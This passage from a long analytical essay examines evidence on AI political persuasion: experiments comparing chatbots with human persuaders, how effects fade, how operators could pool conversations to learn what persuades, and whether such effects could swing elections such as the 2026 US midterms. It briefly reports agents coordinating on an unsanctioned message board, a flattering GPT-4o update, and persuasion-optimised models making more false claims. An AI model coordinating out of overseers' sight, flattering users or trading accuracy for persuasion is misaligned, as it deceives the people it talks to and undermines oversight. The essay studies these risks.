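A better test would have the AI make either five or twenty claims to people chosen at random, in messages of the same length and at the same speed. If both versions changed people's views equally, that would be strong evidence against the theory. It would also count against the theory if human persuaders using prepared text delivered 37 claims per conversation and were still much less persuasive than the AI.

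Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade people, but they cannot tell from their data which is correct. Each claim may add a little to the effect. People may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, regardless of its content. Or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In the pension example, an early retiree might ignore everything about public debt but change her mind when she learns of the exemption. If the third reason is correct, a system that had already learned which argument worked on people like her could leave out most of the others.

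The claims do not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect dishonesty when a partner made more inaccurate claims. Rand said that lies are not more compelling than the truth, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But a model pushed to make more claims tends to make more false ones.

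### How much of the change lasts

Vargiu and Nai report that roughly one-third of the effect remained a month or more after the American conversations. For a likely Trump voter who had moved 3.9 points, that is a little over one point.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a longer delay of five to ten months, about ten for most participants. In September 2026, they asked participants from the first three experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did so, about two-thirds of the original group. Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

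The AI had therefore kept about a seventh of its effect. The researchers had thought its effect might fade faster than that of the human persuaders, because a long, immediate reply gives the reader less chance to think of objections, and people tend to hold unexamined views less firmly. They did not see this happen, but they had not preregistered the follow-up, and the remaining human effect was so small that it allowed only a rough comparison.

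How much the decay matters depends on how soon the person makes the decision. The effect of a conversation in the week before an election needs to last only a few days. A pension reform may take two years to pass parliament, and hardly any of a single conversation's effect would last that long. An operator could respond by talking with the same people repeatedly, as the developer of a popular assistant already does. No one knows whether a tenth conversation would add to the effect of the earlier ones, restore what had faded, or bore the person. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research, and it is probably the most important gap in the evidence for this premise.

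### From attitudes to actions

Political campaigns want votes and donations, so a higher rating is useful to them only if people act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were not correlated. In that work, conversations packed with information were also less effective at getting people to take political action.

The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Participants had a £1 bonus, and after a conversation they could give any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, competed against Claude Opus 4.6. This time the model was instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves.

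People who talked with the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than people who had talked about something unrelated, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and the donors it persuaded gave larger amounts. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

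This is better evidence than another rating scale would have been, because the participants gave up real money. But the sum was small, they had only just received it, and it went to a well-known charity that few people dislike. A regular donation from wages or a vote would be a harder test, and none of these studies checked how anyone voted. The researchers warn that the result may not extend to decisions with higher stakes.

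### From paid participants to everyone else

The participants in the British and American experiments had chosen to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to read 294-word messages to the end. A voter who opens an app to find a recipe has no such reason. The researchers reply that the AI's lead held in participants' first session and in 45 of the 49 groups they examined by age, politics and other characteristics. That answers the concern that a few unusual or practised participants produced the result. But everyone in those groups had agreed to take part, so the comparison can't be used to tell how people who refuse such studies would respond. The researchers accept that others may respond differently.

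Participants may also report a change of mind out of politeness, because they guess that the researchers want one. Nature Asia points out that participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues answer that politeness would hardly last for months, and their follow-up makes it very unlikely that the whole effect was pretence. But 11 of the initial 12.9 points had gone by then, so the follow-up does not show that all of the initial change was sincere. Some of those 11 points were probably real changes of mind that faded, and some may have been politeness. Politeness is a weaker explanation for the AI's lead over human persuaders, since participants had the same reason to be polite to both.

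In ordinary political life, people also meet many competing messages and can ignore any of them, as Vargiu and Nai note. In these experiments, each participant heard one side for several minutes without interruption. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that 14 minutes of sustained attention would be hard to obtain outside a paid survey, so their results describe the effect on people who are already listening.

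All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to. The researchers think the AI's lead may not extend to friends, doctors and others whom a person already trusts, and earlier work found that messages between friends can be unusually effective. A new campaign chatbot would be at a disadvantage against people like these. But someone may trust an assistant they have relied on for years more than they trust most people, and none of these experiments tested such an assistant.

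## Pooling what many conversations reveal

The professional canvassers in the British experiments had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they passed on little of what they learned. An AI system could combine the lessons of far more conversations. The third premise of the strong claim is that combining them would increase the system's influence.

Operators can pool what an AI learns from many conversations in four main ways: by summarising stored conversations, giving instances shared notes, training the model on past conversations, or running controlled trials of different messages. Summaries and notes mostly show what people think, while training and trials can also show what changes their minds, which is harder to find out.

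### Summarising stored conversations

One person would need more than 40 years of full-time work to read a million transcripts at five minutes each. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a model read transcripts instead.

Clio first records attributes of each conversation, such as its language, its length and a short phrase for what the user wanted. It then turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings, and groups conversations whose embeddings are close. A model reads a sample of conversations from each group and writes a title and summary for the group. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

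The analyst doesn't have to know what to look for. In the pension example, a group of complaints about the early-retirement clause would appear even if nobody had suspected a problem. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese were unusually likely to be about elder care. They also found a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, a pattern they could not have seen in any single conversation.

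To check the method, the researchers generated almost 20,000 artificial transcripts with a known mix of topics. Clio matched them to the right category 94 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for random guessing, although real conversations may be messier. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, processing a million would cost about $490, less than 1 per cent of the $60,000 it might cost to hold the conversations themselves.

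Anthropic designed Clio to hide details about individuals. The software instructs the model to leave out private information, discards groups that come from only a few accounts, and has a model check each summary again at the end. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups with private data, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives reason to doubt that the protection is complete. These safeguards would hardly hinder a campaign that wanted to know which clause upset people, because a summary such as "Many early retirees object to the new minimum age" identifies nobody.

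A company can also ask people questions instead of waiting for them to raise a subject. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), 80,508 people took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions about their hopes and fears for AI, and chose follow-up questions based on their answers. Claude then sorted the transcripts into categories. About 19 per cent of participants mainly wanted AI to help them do better work, and 27 per cent worried that it was unreliable.

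The largest earlier interview studies that Anthropic could find had about 60,000 participants each. Before this study, Anthropic had tried its interviewer on only 1,250 professionals. Other organisations can do something similar, since *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) offers researchers an open-source platform for AI-led interviews with thousands of people. In Anthropic's study, the information went to a small team of human researchers. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the AI instances learned from each other's interviews during the week.

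Political campaigns bought a similar service before the November 2026 US midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how AI agents exchanged text messages with voters on behalf of candidates. One of these candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. His campaign received the full transcript of every conversation, a summary, and a score for how much the voter agreed with him.

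Convos.ai, a supplier of these agents, scores voters from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). Campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again. Parsi also used the scores to find voters who disagreed with him, and he phoned many of them himself.

The score is a software estimate of a voter's position. It does not show whether the conversation changed her position, because she might have given the same answers to a neutral pollster. The campaign would need a comparison group to measure the conversation's effect.

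### Shared notes and documents

Other instances can use a lesson only if something puts it into their context windows. The simplest way is to give every instance the same document. Convos.ai's clients load a "knowledge base" of speeches, press releases and campaign web pages, and the agent discusses only what is in it. This information goes from the campaign to voters, but if voters keep asking about a hospital closure that the documents don't mention, a staff member can read the transcripts and add a page.

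A more ambitious system would let the instances write the pages. After each conversation, the instance would save a short note, such as "retired nurse, worried about the minimum age, relieved to hear of the exemption". When another nurse started a conversation, the software would find the notes about people most like her and add them to the new instance's context window. Other instances could use what one had learned within seconds, without any change to the model's weights.

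The context window limits how much any instance can use. The short conversations in the earlier cost estimate contain about 3,300 tokens each, so a million-token window would hold about 300 of them. A million conversations would total 3.3 billion tokens, so each instance would have to work from a summary or a small selection. A poor search could miss an important note.

Shared notes can also spread mistakes. If one instance wrongly concludes that nurses care mostly about tax, thousands of others may start by asking nurses about tax. The nurses will politely discuss it, and the new notes will appear to confirm the old one.

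Consumer assistants that remember past chats generally keep a separate memory for each user, and developers can bar instances from sharing memory. But agents can already coordinate through shared text when they find a place to put it, as OpenAI's agents did on an unsanctioned message board in the Hugging Face attack. Those agents were working on a computing task rather than trying to win over voters.

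### Training every copy

Training a model on past conversations changes its weights, so every instance of the new version has the lessons from those conversations without having to read them. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, considers this kind of sharing a great advantage that AI has over people.

Suppose a thousand copies of a model each process a different text. Each copy calculates how to adjust its weights to do better on its text. Software then averages the adjustments and applies the result to every copy. The copies stay identical, but each has learned from all thousand texts. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Brains can't average their connections, so a student has to learn by imitating what a teacher says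 and does. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

In a later interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he adds that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they do this. If each spoken word carries 10 bits of information, a person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need almost 1,300 years to convey that much.

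This comparison exaggerates the advantage for persuasion. The copies can exchange a trillion bits about their weights, but a conversation with a voter about pensions produces very little evidence of what persuades people. At best, the operator gets one rating before the conversation and one after, both affected by mood and politeness. If nobody records whether the voter changed her mind, training on the transcript can teach the model how voters talk about pensions but little about how to persuade them.

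Today's chatbots do not average their weights while they talk to people, either. Developers collect data, train a new version and release it later. A system on that schedule would have to rely on notes to use what it learned from Tuesday morning's complaints in Tuesday evening's messages, as the pension example requires.

Developers have already trained widely used models on signals from users. OpenAI, for example, used user ratings to train a flattering update to GPT-4o. This kind of training makes a model better at whatever the signal measures. If a developer rewarded replies after which people said they agreed with a policy, every copy of the model would become better at getting people to say they agree.

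### A chief executive whose copies report back

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel combines several of these methods when he imagines a company run entirely by AI. A human chief executive such as Google's Sundar Pichai depends on filtered reports, because no one could follow every product and customer. Patel imagines replacing him with "mega-Sundar", a central AI that sends out smaller, specialised copies of itself. The copies would write software, answer customers and negotiate, and mega-Sundar would then absorb what they had learned.

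Patel suggests the copies could report by writing summaries, by directly editing the central model's weights, or by passing on the numbers a model calculates internally before it produces words. The last method would avoid losing detail when those numbers are turned into words. In a footnote, however, he wonders whether AIs would do better to keep using something like words, since having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters.

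If the customers were voters, this would be close to the strong claim. But Patel describes AIs that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

He also thinks that a firm's internal plans will go wrong without an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. A persuasion system would have much poorer feedback. Elections are years apart, and nobody can tell from the result which of a million conversations helped. Between elections, the system would have to judge its success from what people told it, so it might get better at getting people to agree politely than at changing how they vote.

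Patel's other worry is that the AI executives would know everything about the firm while the shareholders knew almost nothing. A campaign manager running such a system would be in much the same position as the shareholders. She could order the conversations and read the summaries, but would struggle to notice if the system left something out.

### Testing messages on a million people

An honest analyst can still misread transcripts. Suppose voters who discuss the early-retirement exemption end up more favourable to the reform than those who don't. The exemption may have persuaded them, or they may have asked about it because they were already looking for a reason to say yes. The operator can settle the question with a controlled trial, assigning people at random to hear about either the exemption or public debt and then comparing the two groups' average attitudes.

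Campaigns did this before they had chatbots. In a 2024 article, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed a large archive of campaigns' own experiments. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* lists six corrections to the article, which do not change its conclusions. Software companies also routinely compare versions of a product by giving them to different users. No developer is known to have tested political messages this way on the users of a general assistant, although doing so would need little new technology.

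It would need a lot of people. Suppose attitudes after a conversation have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 25 points. The operator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point between two messages, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people needed for each message is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 1² ≈ 9,800

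The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. A million conversations are enough to compare about 100 messages. If the messages differ by only half a point, each needs four times as many people, so a million conversations are enough to compare about 25.

A set of 100 messages has 4,950 pairs to compare. Even if all the messages worked equally well, a 5 per cent risk of error in each comparison would produce about 250 apparent differences. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely would raise the number of people needed per message to about 35,000, so a million conversations could compare only 29 messages.

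An operator can reduce the number of people needed. If people rate the policy before the conversation as well as after it, the analysis can subtract much of the variation that already existed. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, the number needed per message falls from 9,800 to about 3,500. The operator can also drop weak messages early, and may accept a good message even if it isn't the best.

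A popular assistant would have plenty of conversations. At the rate people used ChatGPT in mid-2025, a million conversations with ten user messages each would take about six minutes to accumulate. But few users would be discussing pensions, and fewer still would rate a policy on a scale before and after the conversation.

Larger trials would also bring diminishing returns. Suppose the true effects of the possible messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 messages will typically beat the average by about 2.5 points, and a trial with a million people will capture most of that gain. With ten billion conversations, ten thousand times as many, the operator could test a million messages just as carefully, but the best would beat the average by only about 4.9 points, less than double the earlier gain.

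This calculation treats each message as a random draw. A system that understood why the winning messages worked could write better ones for the next round and keep improving. But the effects of real messages may vary less than the calculation assumes. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, question the widespread idea that seemingly minor stimuli can easily manipulate voters. If the effects of messages had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, the trial with a million people would gain about 0.3 points.

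### What earlier conversations taught the AI

The best direct evidence on pooling comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested what makes some AI systems more persuasive than others. The study appeared in the journal Science in December 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

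Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments. As in the contests against human persuaders, participants rated a political position before and after a conversation, and a comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Participants also explained their initial view in writing. Each conversation was with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and averaged about nine minutes.

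Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o from the first experiment to train a reward model, which predicted how much a given reply would change a person's belief. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the person the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers also tried a simpler method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

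They measured these gains separately from the gains due to larger models, better instructions and information about the participant:

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025, compared with August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Reward model, added to open-source models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
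| Reward model, added to AI companies' own finished models | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 0.3 (not clearly above zero) |

The largest gain came from post-training, since the two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size. But only OpenAI knows what it changed between them, and it may not have used any political conversations. Only the rows for the reward model and for imitation measure what a system gains from other people's conversations.

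The reward model substantially increased the effect of the open-source models. For a small model that could run on a laptop, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Pooled data might therefore help a small political group catch up with a large company.

The reward model helped much less with models that were already good. The gain of 0.6 points is an average over two experiments, one of which found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write such similar replies each time that the reward model has little to choose between. They also think their method understates what is possible, because all the candidate replies followed the same instruction, and a reward model that could choose among different strategies might do better. A developer could also use far more than 56,283 conversations and train the persuading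 model directly. The study supports the premise that pooling adds something, but the gain it measured for the strongest models is small.

The researchers compared eight instructions, including storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The instruction to give facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to persuade. Chen and colleagues did not find the same advantage for facts, so even this general lesson may not hold for every model.

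Some of the changes made the AI less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points in the open-source models, and the share was about 13 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. The conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, but 30 per cent of the claims in them were inaccurate. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

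The study also found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, whereas Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interaction. The conversations also gave people much more to read, so the extra information may partly explain why they were more persuasive.

### General lessons and personal ones

Public worry about political data has often focused on personalisation, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation. They trained others on conversations that included both of these and nine further details, such as age, party, and trust in AI. They also gave the same information to the reward model to help select replies.

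On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The instruction to give facts, which was identical for everyone, added about five times as much as personalisation did on average. Summarising the result in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) writes that personalising the answers "did not do very much".

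There is also a statistical reason to expect general lessons to come first. To compare two messages among early retirees, an operator needs 9,800 early retirees for each message. If one user in twenty has retired early, finding that many takes 196,000 conversations, so a million conversations can compare only five messages for that group, but 100 for the general public. Comparing messages for narrower groups, such as early retirees who rent their homes and distrust the government, quickly uses up even a very large number of conversations.

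So pooling seems more useful for learning what persuades people in general than for learning which words suit each person. But the experiment compared an AI given information about the participant beforehand with one that could learn about her during the conversation, and could still read and answer her objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of the advance information, and are little guide to the value of responding to what she says. The reward model also scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, so the general lessons it learned may have included what to say at different points in a conversation.

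The advance information was also thin, consisting of nine survey answers. Someone who has used an assistant for years may have told it about her divorce, her debts and the colleague she envies. A system with that history might find an argument that the survey answers would not suggest, but no one has tested this in a large trial.

The personalisation result also shows that learning what people think doesn't necessarily make it easier to change their minds. Giving the AI each person's opinion and reasons for it made it hardly more persuasive. In the same study, deep canvassing worked less well than simply asking the AI to persuade. Yet Vector Political, a Democratic firm that ran texting agents in the midterms, told CBS News that it had trained its AI to deep canvass. That method might get voters to reveal what they think but do little to change it, although a paid nine-minute conversation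 may not be a fair test of a method that depends on patience.

Knowing people's opinions can still be powerful in other ways. A campaign can spend its money on voters who already agree with it but might not turn out. A government that learns what early retirees dislike can change the bill, as the official does in the pension example. The retirees then support the reform without being persuaded, because it is now a better deal for them. A system that pooled conversations might therefore gain more influence by finding out which changes people would accept than by finding better arguments for the original plan.

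### Where the pooled picture could be wrong

People may not tell an AI what they think. CBS News reports that most US states do not require campaigns to disclose that a voter is texting with an AI. Even voters who know may not realise that the campaign can read the whole exchange, and they might say less if they did. But some people are more open with a machine. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said a woman texted with one of his firm's AI agents for at least half an hour, then described coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never told anyone. This is one story from someone who sells the service, but it fits the many personal accounts in Anthropic's interviews.

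People would also have more reason to lie once they knew their answers affected policy. Early retirees might threaten to vote against the government over a clause that merely annoys them. An opposing group could send in thousands of scripted complaints, much as the spam network sent scripted requests to Claude. A system that reacted to such complaints within hours would be easier to fool than a ministry that took months to consult the public.

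The people who talk to a system may also differ from the public, and talking to more of them does not correct for this. Suppose half the country supports a reform but 60 per cent of an assistant's users do. A poll of a million users will give almost exactly 60 per cent, which is 10 points too high, while a random sample of 1,000 citizens will usually be within about 3 points of the truth. Anthropic warns that its interviewees were active users who already found Claude valuable, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. To learn about Americans in general, it ran a separate study, in which only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Campaigns that texted voters in the midterms had a similar problem, because most of those voters never replied.

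An operator can partly correct this bias by giving more weight to groups that are under-represented among its users. The bias matters less if the operator only wants to persuade its own users, but it matters a great deal if a government uses the system to learn what the country wants.

Contracts and privacy rules further limit which conversations can be pooled. Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers from their published results, including companies that connect their own software to Claude. If the official in the pension example uses an assistant under a business contract, the system may be unable to combine the official's conversation with those of the voters. A chief executive willing to break the rules could order engineers to remove these legal and policy barriers, but the engineers would know, and a leak could cost the company its business customers.

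Much of what people reveal is also local or soon out of date. Detecting a 1-point difference between two messages about a town's hospital takes 19,600 people, so a town with 5,000 adults is too small, however many conversations the system holds elsewhere. If the government drops the early-retirement clause on Wednesday, most of what the system learned about it on Tuesday is useless. The system can keep up with such news through shared notes, but these record what people said, not what would change their minds. Trials and training can reveal what persuades people, but they take longer and work best for lessons that stay true across many places and months.

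## From persuaded individuals to public opinion

A message that wins a controlled trial changes public opinion only if enough people hear it, and most of the American voters whom campaigns texted with AI agents in 2026 never replied. The fourth premise of the strong claim is that individual effects add up. One way to estimate the total is to follow a campaign's messages from first contact to lasting change:

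lasting votes gained = people contacted × share who engage × share of those who switch × share of switches that last − votes lost to opposing messages

### From 23,000 texts to five votes

Ace Parsi's congressional campaign in West Virginia provides real figures for the first two terms. According to CBS News, its AI agent texted 23,000 people, and about 400 of them (1.7 per cent) had a back-and-forth conversation with it. Vector Political had a slightly lower rate, with over 3 million texts leading to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent.

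Neither organisation has reported how many of these people changed their vote, so the next two terms are guesses based on experiments. The pro-Harris chatbot in the 2024 experiment moved likely Trump voters an average of 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The average shift would have been about the same if one person in 25 had moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else had moved, so suppose that one in 25 switches their vote. About a third of the effect on ratings remained a month or more later, so suppose also that a third of the switches last.

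| Step | Rate | 23,000 texts | 100 million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1.7% (reported) | 400 | 1.7 million |
| People who switch | 1 in 25 (assumed) | 16 | 70,000 |
| Switches that last | 1 in 3 (assumed) | 5 | 23,000 |

Parsi's campaign would have gained about five lasting votes, before subtracting any that his opponent's messages won back.

Even five is probably too high. The rate of one in 25 comes from people who opposed the candidate, but some of the 400 must have already supported Parsi, and supporters may be the most likely to answer. If half of them were supporters, the estimate drops from five votes to fewer than three. The people in the experiment had also agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted about six minutes, while a voter who answers a text can stop after two messages.

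Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this problem in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. When they compared transcripts, paid participants from Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who had reached the chatbot through an advertisement on Meta's platforms. They also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would survive if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent, with a range of 1 to 60. If AI conversations also kept only 14 per cent of their effect, Parsi would have gained less than one vote, and 100 million texts would yield about 3,200.

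The assumption about lasting switches could be wrong in the other direction. A campaign that sent all its texts in the final week would keep most of the people who switched, since they would vote before the effect faded.

### When so few votes could decide an election

In a national election with 100 million votes, 23,000 lasting switches amount to 0.023 per cent of the vote. Because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, the margin would change by twice that, or about 0.05 percentage points.

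Some elections are that close. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a total of about 43,000 votes. If about 21,500 of his voters there had switched to Donald Trump, in the right proportions across the three states, the Electoral College would have tied. The 23,000 switches would have been just enough for a tie if they had all been in those states.

But a campaign could not have put them all in those three states. About 11.7 million people voted there, so 100 million texts would have meant more than eight for each voter, and the eighth would probably get fewer replies than the first. On the same assumptions, one text per voter would have produced about 2,700 lasting switches, or about 8,100 if none had faded by election day. In Florida in 2000, by contrast, George W. Bush won by 537 votes, so 269 switches would have reversed the result. One text to each of the state's six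 million voters would have produced about 1,400 lasting switches.

So a text campaign of this kind could decide a race with a margin below about one vote in 2,000, but it would not make an unpopular policy popular.

### What it costs to find someone to talk to

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. To study the second step, they ran survey experiments with 10,417 participants and found that Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos made by people. In the first experiment, the models and the videos each raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later, and the researchers used this figure in their cost estimates.

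To find people who would talk to a chatbot, they then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, which produced 55 conversations. Next they offered $1 to anyone who took part and worked out what it would cost to hire people through Prolific.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements and $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
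| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, and she may still vote for the same candidate as before.

Running the AI cost only about 5 cents of the $3.68, and the rest paid for people's attention, so a free model would reduce the cost per persuaded voter only from $74 to about $73. Halving the price of attention would reduce it to $37. At the original price of attention, a model that was 50% more persuasive would reduce it to $49. That much improvement is plausible, because newer models beat campaign-style advertisements when Chen and colleagues tested them in 2026.

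The comparison with YouTube is much less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers calculated the advertisement's cost of $100 per persuaded voter by assuming that a real advertisement keeps only 1 per cent of its experimental effect, the lowest estimate any of their 12 experts gave, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. With the experts' median of 14 per cent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent, it would cost between about $340 and $530. The researchers also used campaign practitioners' estimate of $50 per thousand viewings, although the price in Google's own data was between $2.70 and $8.10. Their figures are therefore better read as the most that AI could save a campaign than as a typical saving.

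Audience size is another limit. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered payment, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million adults saw it and responded at that rate, about 57,000 would change their view. Chen and colleagues suspect this estimate is too high, since people tend to respond better to a university than to other senders.

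### The case that attention is the bottleneck

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Oxford, accepts that AI systems can persuade people, which he calls the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such difficulties to limit AI persuasion, for good or bad purposes, for the foreseeable future.

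Simon estimated in an interview with BBC News Brasil, published by Gazeta as *Por que impacto da IA em eleições pode estar sendo exagerado*, that people have about four hours a day left after sleep, work and housework. Political messages compete for those hours with entertainment and other people. He also argues that producing more misinformation would achieve little, because it works on people who want their views confirmed and they can already find plenty of it online. He and the psychologist Sacha Altay examined elections held in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that other factors, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI.

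Simon's argument about demand applies best to propaganda people come across in a social media feed. It applies less well to a woman who asks an assistant which candidate would keep her local clinic open, because she wants an answer. She may also ask during working hours, which his four-hour figure excludes.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that AI's success in studies does not carry over to the real world. He calls what happens in the studies "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered their attention, whereas a canvasser has to start talking before the voter shuts the door. He also thinks their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Participants trust the AI by default, and it can write them long paragraphs.

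He reasons that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to a persuader better than any human expert, so we should see the results. He looks for these results in advertisements, text canvassing, polls and foreign influence operations, and finds no sign of them. He limits his argument to direct communication, which leaves out cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

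Text canvassing is the most relevant of these because it uses conversation. The 1.7 per cent reply rate, which Tadepalli takes as evidence that it did not work, only measures how many people talked to the agent. The agent may have persuaded many or few of the 400 who replied. We would also need to know, for comparison, how many voters reply to human volunteers' texts. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group aligned with the Democrats, told CBS News that some voters who would not talk to an organiser at the door might talk to a chatbot.

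Tadepalli adds that, in the same campaign, 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, a figure that came from Vector Political. If it applies to the firm's 35,000 conversations, between 3,500 and 7,000 voters spent at least an hour in one, although an hour of texting can include long pauses. Few people give a political advertisement that much time, but a few thousand voters spread over many races would rarely decide any of them.

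### The midterms of November 2026

The American midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 of them, with more than $187 million spent promoting them, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. In 2024, that spending was about $50,000. Some of the advertisements showed events that never took place. In one, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughed at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In another, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, defaced a Bible.

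Republican candidates and groups had accounted for 88 per cent of this spending by mid-October, and only 27 per cent of the advertisements disclosed their use of AI, according to La Notizia's *Midterm Usa, tra siti di partito travestiti da giornali locali e slop*. Democrats then won in a landslide, and El-Sayed and Talarico both won their races. Tadepalli points out that the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that Republicans should have done better than their polls if AI advertising had changed many minds.

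The election results do make a large effect less likely. If the advertisements had caused a late swing of five points towards the Republicans, something else would have had to move voters nine points towards the Democrats to leave them four points above their polls.

They are a poor guide to smaller effects. The 100 million texts would produce a change of 0.05 points, about one-eightieth of the error in the polls. The comparison with polls can also detect only persuasion that the polls missed. If an advertisement won over voters in September, the October polls would already have counted them as Republicans. No one knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and they might have lost by more.

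The same reasoning could also support the opposite conclusion. CBS News and Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* name campaigns and groups that used AI to text with voters, and those were Democratic or leaned Democratic. El-Sayed's campaign, for example, paid $170,000 to Daisychain, whose AI holds personalised text conversations. Democrats did better than their polls, so someone could credit the chatbots. But on the assumptions above, Vector Political's 35,000 conversations would have produced about 470 lasting switches across all the races it worked on, too few to detect in a national result, whichever way it went.

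The advertisements also provide little evidence about conversation. An advertisement made with AI still cannot answer a viewer's questions, and most of the $187 million was spent on showing the advertisements, as with any other kind. CNA reports that many of them showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have seen them as manipulative.

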